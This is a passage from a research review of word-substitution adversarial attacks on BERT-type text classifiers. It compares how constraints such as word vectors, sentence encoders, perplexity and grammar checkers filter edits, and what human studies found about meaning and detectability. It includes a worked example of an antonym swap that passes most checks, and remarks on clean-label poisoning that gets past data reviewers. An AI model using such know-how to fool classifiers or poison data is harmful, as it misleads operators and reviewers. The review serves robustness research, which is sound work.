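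A detector could still look for the swapped words after an earlier stop. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports large differences in frequency between the original words and their replacements for most of the attacks and models tested. These differences don't depend on the model's answer, so an earlier stop could make them less useful for detection only by leaving fewer swapped words in the text.

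Detecting the text may not help the operator much if the attacker wanted it flagged, as in the underconfidence attacks of Obadinma and colleagues. A detector that sends low-confidence texts for human review would help the attacker.

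## Which limits keep edited text fluent and faithful, and do readers agree?

Most limits in published attacks allow edits that readers reject. In the largest study of readers, people correctly identified the sentiment of 72% of the altered reviews, but they recognized 60% as altered and mostly thought the meaning had changed. Stricter limits produce better text but make most attacks fail.

### What each limit checks

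A cap on changed words limits the number of edits but not their effect. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) point out in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* that inserting the single word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

Word-vector similarity compares the old word with the new one. Many attacks use counter-fitted vectors, whose designers moved synonyms closer together and antonyms farther apart. TextFooler accepts a substitute if the cosine similarity of the two words' vectors is at least 0.5.

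In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) tested how well these vectors separate valid swaps from invalid ones. They called a swap valid if the lexical database WordNet lists the new word as a synonym for the old word in the sense used in the text. For example, "recommend" in "I highly recommend it" can be validly replaced with "commend" but not with "urge", because "urge" matches a different sense of "recommend".

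The vectors scored 0.98 at distinguishing valid synonyms from antonyms, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They scored only 0.63 at distinguishing valid synonyms from synonyms of the wrong sense, and 0.43 at distinguishing them from other forms of the same word, such as "recommends". The vectors tend to place these forms closer to the original word than they place valid synonyms, so a higher threshold favours swaps that only change a word's ending.

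A part-of-speech check stops an adjective from replacing a noun, but it doesn't stop most antonyms, because they have the same part of speech as the word they replace. TextFooler's check also lets nouns and verbs replace each other, which may explain why the attack once turned "which forces us to confront" into "which vigour we to confronted".

Some attacks add a grammar checker, but it misses many wrong endings. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which the checker LanguageTool had found no errors, then changed an average of 4.37 verbs per item to the wrong form. LanguageTool found an average of only 0.97 errors per item in the changed text.

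A masked language model such as BERT estimates which words would fit a gap. BERT-Attack takes the 48 likeliest candidates, while the CLARE attack takes every word with a probability above 0.005, a tenth of KALLIMA's minimum. Few of the words that fit are synonyms. Among BERT's top 30 suggestions for a masked word, Chiang and Lee found an average of 0.44 WordNet synonyms, counting every sense of the word, and 0.06 antonyms. The 30 words with the nearest counter-fitted vectors included an average of 1.23 synonyms and no antonyms. A good substitute need not be a WordNet synonym, but most of the candidates were unrelated words that later checks have to remove.

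A sentence encoder turns a passage into one vector, so an attacker can measure how similar the passage is before and after an edit. TextFooler and BAE apply the encoder to a window of 15 words around the latest swap. When Chiang and Lee replaced one to ten words in news items, similarity fell about as much with antonyms as with synonyms. It stayed above roughly 0.80 even when the replacements were random common words, and many attacks accept values of 0.85 or lower.

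Perplexity measures fluency. For a text of n words, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)),

where p is the probability a language model gives each word after reading the words before it. Because the formula averages over the text, a long text can hide an odd word. If a swap lowers one word's probability from 0.1 to 0.001 and leaves the others unchanged, perplexity rises by 58% in a text of ten words but by only 2% in a text of 200.

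### One swap, seven tests and a reader

Suppose an attacker changes "I found the second half boring" to "I found the second half interesting". The table gives the likely result of each test, based on how the test works rather than on measurements.

| Limit | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| At most 25% of words changed | Pass | One word in six is 17% |
| Same part of speech | Pass | Both words are adjectives |
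| Grammar checker | Pass | The new sentence is correct |
| Masked-language-model probability | Pass | Both words fit the gap |
| Sentence-encoder similarity | Pass | Antonyms score about as well as synonyms |
| Perplexity | Pass | The new sentence is fluent |
| Counter-fitted word vectors | Fail | The vectors keep antonyms apart |

A reader would reject the swap at once because it reverses the opinion. Of the seven tests, only the word-vector test is likely to detect it, and BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE don't use that test.

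Word vectors don't prevent every reversal of meaning. TextFooler, which uses them, replaced "impossible" with "conceivable" in a film review that "dares us to say why either is impossible". In another, it changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable". *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) includes both in a sample of ten randomly chosen attacks.

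### When the comparison text moves

The effect of a similarity limit also depends on which two texts the attacker compares. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) write in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that TextFooler compares each new version with the previous one, not the original, so small changes can add up. The same can happen in the pseudocode of Subedi and colleagues.

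Chiang and Lee say TextFooler compares the edited text with the original, so the two accounts conflict, but Hauser and colleagues measured how much the choice matters. The table shows TextFooler's success rate against BERT.

| Sentence-encoder limit | News topics | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| 0.88, against the previous version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| 0.88, against the original | 25.0% | 49.2% |

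The threshold blocked almost nothing when the edited text was compared with the previous version. When the edited text was compared with the original, the same threshold blocked most of the attacks on news items and nearly half of those on Yelp reviews. Two papers that report the same threshold may therefore have tested very different attacks.

### Reject, penalize or trade off

Most attacks enforce their limits by discarding any candidate that violates them, however much it would have lowered the probability of the correct class. A candidate that barely meets the limits counts as valid. This method is easy to understand and guarantees that every result meets the stated limits.

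An attacker can instead subtract points for bad edits. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues do this in their attack, GBDA, which needs full access to the model. It minimizes

margin loss + λ_lm · (−ln p(text)) + λ_sim · (1 − BERTScore).

The second term penalizes text to which a language model assigns low probability. The third uses BERTScore, which matches each word of the original with the most similar word in the edited text, using vectors that depend on context. The two λ values weight these penalties and are unrelated to the λ of a drop goal.

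Penalties let an attack trade some fluency or similarity for gains on its other terms, at a rate set by the penalty weights. With λ_sim at 20, one of the settings in the GBDA experiments, a fall of 0.1 in BERTScore adds two points to the objective being minimized. The change still lowers the total if it reduces the other terms by more than two. LBA's quality score also uses fixed weights, but only to choose which proposals to query.

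The margin loss is

max(s_Y − s_other + κ, 0),

where s_Y is the raw score of the correct class and s_other is the highest score of any other class. It reaches zero only when the wrong class leads by κ. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues tried values of 3, 5 and 10. In a two-class model, even a lead of 3 means a probability of 95% for the wrong class, so the search aims well past the flip. The final test is milder: GBDA samples up to 100 texts from its optimized distribution and stops at the first one that the model misclassifies.

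The same formula could express a milder goal. If κ were −0.85, the loss in a two-class model would reach zero once the probability of the correct class fell to 0.70. After that, only the two penalties, which favour fluent text close to the original, would guide the search. The paper defines κ as positive, so it doesn't test this.

GBDA reduced BERT's accuracy on news topics from 95.1% to 2.5%, with an average sentence-encoder similarity of 0.82. In its printed examples, the fluency penalty kept a news item about Turkey's accession talks with the European Union readable. The same item attacked without the penalty contained "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage negotiations".

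But the readable version reports accession talks with Barcelona. In another example, the attack changed "There is no assigned value" to "There is varying assigned value" in a statement about pesticide limits, and the classifier changed its answer from contradiction to entailment. The paper presents this as a successful attack that keeps most of the meaning, but a reader could reasonably agree with the classifier's new answer.

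A third approach treats success and subtlety as separate objectives and looks for good compromises between them. In *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021) give their HydraText attack three objectives: fooling the model, changing few words and staying similar to the original. They were responding to attacks that aim only to fool the model. On four film reviews, they showed that a greedy search for the lowest probability of the correct class kept swapping more words while similarity fell.

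In this kind of search, one version beats another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The numbers for the following versions of one review are invented.

| Version | Words changed | Probability of correct class | Similarity | Beaten by another? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.80 | 0.97 | No |
| B | 2 | 0.62 | 0.95 | No |
| C | 2 | 0.70 | 0.90 | Yes, by B |
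| D | 3 | 0.45 | 0.88 | No |

An attacker who must flip the label would choose D. One who needs the probability to drop by 0.3 from 0.99 could stop at B, which changes one fewer word and stays closer to the original. A search like this could therefore show how much less each text has to change when the attacker stops earlier, without a separate run for each goal. HydraText itself returns a text that fools the model.

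Liu, Lu and colleagues compared HydraText with five other attacks in experiments covering 44,237 attacked texts. They report that its success rates were competitive, its edits were less perceptible and people found its texts harder to distinguish from human writing. Unlike the label-only method of Maheshwary and colleagues, HydraText may pass through versions that don't fool the model before it reaches one that does. It still needs good similarity measures, because a search that maximizes a sentence encoder's similarity score will keep an antonym if the score doesn't reflect the change in meaning.

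### Thresholds that people chose

Morris and colleagues used human judgments to set new limits for TextFooler. They showed workers pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other generally preserves the meaning of a sentence. Based on the answers, they raised the minimum cosine similarity for counter-fitted vectors from TextFooler's 0.5 to 0.9.

They then used that word limit to generate texts at five sentence-encoder thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99. For each threshold, ten people rated each of 100 texts on whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The average rating reached about 4 ("agree") at a threshold of 0.98. That threshold is specific to their encoder, a version of BERT trained to judge similarity.

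The resulting attack, TFAdjusted, keeps TextFooler's search and adds LanguageTool to block detectable grammar errors. The table compares the two attacks on BERT classifiers.

| Texts | Success: TextFooler | Success: TFAdjusted | Meaning rating: TextFooler | Meaning rating: TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Full film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
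| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

With all the limits in place, attack success fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. The word-vector limit had the largest effect. When Morris and colleagues removed it and kept the others, success on film-review sentences rose from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing only the sentence-encoder limit raised it to 28.7%, and removing only the grammar checker raised it to 11.6%.

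A better search didn't make up for the strict limits. A genetic algorithm under them succeeded on 12.0% of the film-review sentences but used more than 160 times as many queries. Morris and colleagues conclude that models are fairly robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar, although about one film-review sentence in ten remained vulnerable.

The ratings are averages over many texts, so some texts may have lost their meaning even if the mean is above 4. The judges also disagreed a lot. At the chosen threshold, on average only 5.6 out of ten judges picked the most common answer.

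Hauser and colleagues object that thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98 reject many edits that people accept. They tested looser thresholds, always comparing the edited text with the original. With 0.7 for words and 0.85 for sentences, TextFooler succeeded on 22.5% of news items and 42.6% of Yelp reviews. Raising the thresholds to 0.8 and 0.90 reduced success to 7.5% and 11.1%. The trade-off between success and quality therefore appears even at looser thresholds.

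TFAdjusted's word-vector limit favours changes to word endings, and its grammar checker, LanguageTool, misses many of them. In one successful attack, TFAdjusted changed "Skip the film" to "Skip the films", which flipped the classifier's label from negative to positive. Morris and colleagues report no new grammar errors, but they counted only those that LanguageTool detected.

### Label, meaning and suspicion

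Researchers ask readers three different questions about edited text, and a text can do well on one and badly on another.

- Does a reader still give the text its original label? TextFooler changed "arthritis patients in Singapore" to "bursitis patients in Malaysia" in a news item. The topic is probably the same, but the facts are wrong.
- Does the text still mean the same? Morris and colleagues imagine a task of sorting passages into modern and early modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" there keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.
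- Does the text look altered? "Gargantuan character interaction" may still pass for praise of a film, but few people would write it in place of "great character interaction".

The attacker's purpose determines which of the readers' judgments matter. Someone spreading an edited false story needs readers to understand the same claim and suspect nothing. In clean-label poisoning, the text must still fit its label and get past anyone who checks the data, but its exact meaning matters less. Morris and colleagues mention illegally shared documents, whose readers know that someone has altered them and don't mind.

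Jin and colleagues say that TextFooler preserves meaning, grammar and the label people would assign. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) provide the most direct test of the claims about meaning and labels. They surveyed 378 adults about film and service reviews of up to 50 words, using nine word-substitution attacks on DistilBERT classifiers.

Each participant saw five altered reviews mixed with five originals and gave the sentiment of each before judging whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it. Later in the survey, participants compared altered reviews with their originals and rated whether the meaning was the same, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes").

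| Attack | Correct sentiment | Meaning kept (1–4) | Suspected of alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 55.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 1.99 | 68.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 | 63.9% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 | 65.5% |
| FGA (genetic search) | 84.2% | 2.67 | 46.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 | 61.5% |
| Kuleshov and colleagues | 86.8% | 2.09 | 63.9% |
| IGA (genetic search) | 87.5% | 2.58 | 59.1% |
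| All altered reviews | 71.9% | 2.11 | 60.3% |
| Original reviews | 88.8% | – | 21.4% |

Comparisons between attacks need some care, because FGA and IGA changed at most 20% of the words and the others up to 40%.

### Readers often keep the label

Dyrmishi and colleagues emphasize that readers disagreed with the dataset's label for 28% of the altered reviews. But readers also disagreed with it for 11% of the originals, so the edits account for about 17 percentage points of the disagreement.

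Agreement varied widely between attacks. Readers agreed with the dataset's label for 55.4% of BAE's and CLARE's reviews, barely more than the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. Both attacks take candidate words from a masked language model and have no word-vector limit, so they can easily swap a word for its opposite. For TextFooler's reviews, agreement was 85.9%, which wasn't significantly different from agreement on the originals. Each attack's figure is based on about 210 judgements, too few to reliably detect a difference of a few points.

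This supports Jin and colleagues on the label, although Yin and colleagues' workers found changed sentiment in some of TextFooler's examples.

### Meaning survives less often

People's ratings of how well TextFooler preserves meaning fall near the middle of the scale in three studies: 3.28 out of 5 in Morris and colleagues' main comparison, 3.47 out of 7 in Hauser and colleagues', and 2.47 out of 4 in Dyrmishi and colleagues'. People can evidently recognize an edited review as positive without thinking it makes the same points as the original.

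Hauser and colleagues collected ratings of individual word swaps from four attacks. For each attack, they had 100 swaps rated as word pairs alone and 100 rated with surrounding text. The table gives the average ratings on a seven-point scale, where 5 means "somewhat agree" that the meaning is the same, and the share of swaps in context that averaged above 5.

| Attack | Word pair alone | In context | Rated above 5 in context |
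|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

PWWS takes its substitutes from WordNet, so its word pairs often looked reasonable until people saw them in the sentence. Chiang and Lee found a likely cause by comparing 26,600 PWWS swaps in news items with WordNet, without asking any readers. About 75% of the swaps used a synonym for the wrong sense of the word, and only 20% matched the right sense. In one item, PWWS replaced "blood" with "lineage" in a sentence about a scientist who had analysed a politician's blood.

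BAE had the lowest ratings even though its sentence-encoder limit, 0.936, was the highest of the four. This agrees with Chiang and Lee's finding that encoders barely distinguish good swaps from bad ones.

Hauser and colleagues go further and claim that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks don't preserve meaning. They calculated this from the share of valid swaps rather than counting valid texts, assuming that a text is valid only if all its swaps are valid and that swaps are independent. If 24% of TextFooler's swaps are valid, a text with two swaps has a 5.8% chance of being valid, and one with three has a 1.4% chance. Averaging over the number of swaps per text gives about 4% valid texts for TextFooler.

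They consider even this figure optimistic, partly because readers are less likely to accept several changes at once. But it could also be too low, because good swaps may cluster in the same texts, for example where a word has many close synonyms. If they clustered perfectly and every text had the same number of swaps, 24% of TextFooler's texts would be valid. The low ratings of individual swaps are therefore firmer evidence than the headline figure.

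The wording of the question can change whether readers say an edit preserves meaning. Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call two texts "similar" when they share most of their words, even if their meanings differ. They therefore highlighted the changes and asked directly about meaning. Even that may not be enough, since many workers in a first trial by Hauser and colleagues agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning, apparently because both words fit the same sentence. Hauser and colleagues then added an explanation and used such pairs to screen out careless answers. High ratings from studies without these precautions deserve some doubt.

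### Readers often spot altered text

Morris and colleagues also mixed original film-review sentences with sentences that TextFooler had altered and asked people which were altered. People identified 570 of 1,000 altered cases and wrongly suspected 186 of 1,000 originals. These numbers appear to count judgements, with ten people judging each of 100 texts per group. Overall, people were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

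For the nine attacks that Dyrmishi and colleagues studied, the corresponding rates were 60.3% and 21.4%, which also gives about 69% correct. This agreement makes the result more convincing because the two studies used different participants and, apart from TextFooler, different attacks.

Participants in both studies were told that a computer had altered some of the texts. Someone reading a review in ordinary life isn't looking for swapped words and would probably notice fewer of them. A person checking training data for poison does look for such oddities, so the studies suit that situation better.

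TFAdjusted's stricter limits made the altered sentences harder to spot, but people were still right 58.8% of the time.

In a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants who found a review suspicious picked out 45% of its altered words. Participants who were told how many words to choose found 52%. Some of these correct picks were luck, since choosing words at random would have found around a fifth of the altered words if the share altered in each review was spread evenly between 0 and 40%.

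Participants were most suspicious of unclear text. They suspected 86.8% of altered reviews whose meaning they rated "not clear", but only 25.5% of those they rated "very clear". Rare words may contribute to this suspicion. In Hauser and colleagues' news data, the typical word that TextFooler replaced had appeared 736 times in the training texts, while its replacement had appeared only 18 times. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because BERT-Attack's replacements were much more common (344 appearances) and participants found its reviews about as suspicious as TextFooler's.

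Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that grammar errors don't make text look altered, but they may have read the answers backwards. In their table, people suspected 44.6% of the reviews when the answer to the grammar question was "yes" and 73.0% when it was "no". They take "yes" to mean that the review contained errors, but the printed question is whether the text *respects* grammar rules, so "yes" would mean that it was correct. On that reading, people were more suspicious of ungrammatical reviews, as one would expect. It would also explain the paper's odd finding that people reported fewer errors in the more heavily edited reviews.

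All of these human studies tested word swaps made by attacks from 2018 to 2021. A current language model can rewrite a whole sentence and may avoid many of the faults that helped readers spot the edited texts, so we can't infer from ratings of word swaps how readers would judge such rewrites.

### Why strict limits and milder goals do different jobs

A strict limit improves each swap, and a milder goal reduces the number of swaps. Hauser and colleagues' simple model can be used to roughly compare the two effects. If each swap independently preserves the meaning with probability v, a text with n swaps preserves it with probability vⁿ.

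| Share of swaps that preserve meaning | 1 swap | 2 swaps | 3 swaps | 4 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% (TextFooler in context) | 24% | 6% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 60% | 60% | 36% | 22% | 13% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 73% | 66% |

Stopping one swap earlier moves a text one column to the left, and a stricter limit moves it down. With TextFooler's loose limits, going from three swaps to two raises the chance that every swap is valid from 1% to 6%. Improving the swaps raises it far more. If 90% of swaps were valid, a text with three swaps would have a 73% chance. The last two rows are illustrations, since none of the studies measured swaps of that quality with the same question.

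The table may also overstate the benefit of stopping earlier. An earlier stop would remove the last swap, which tends to be less harmful than the others because TextFooler picks the most similar of the candidates that complete the flip.

Attacks with milder goals still need a limit on how much the meaning changes, because a single antonym can satisfy any of the goals. A search for the fewest edits may favour antonyms, since the word that reverses an opinion often lowers the probability most.

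A strict limit determines which swaps the attacker may make, but the search still adds permitted swaps until the label flips, so the limit does not replace a milder goal. In Morris and colleagues' tests on film-review sentences, stricter limits reduced the share of changed words from 18.9% to 11.1%, or by about one and a half words per sentence. But the 11.1% average covers only the few sentences that the attack could still flip, which were probably the easiest to flip.

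Strict limits and an earlier stop might work best together. Strict limits exclude many of the strongest swaps, so each remaining swap should move the log-odds less. When swaps are weak, stopping earlier leaves more words unchanged, and it could also let an attack succeed on texts whose labels the permitted swaps cannot flip. None of these studies tested the combination, because they counted an attack as successful only if the label changed.

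In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, reviews with more changed words were more suspicious, less clear and less faithful to the original, but readers were no more likely to give them the wrong sentiment. Changing fewer words may therefore make a text look more natural, but whether readers still give it the right label seems to depend on which words the attacker changes.
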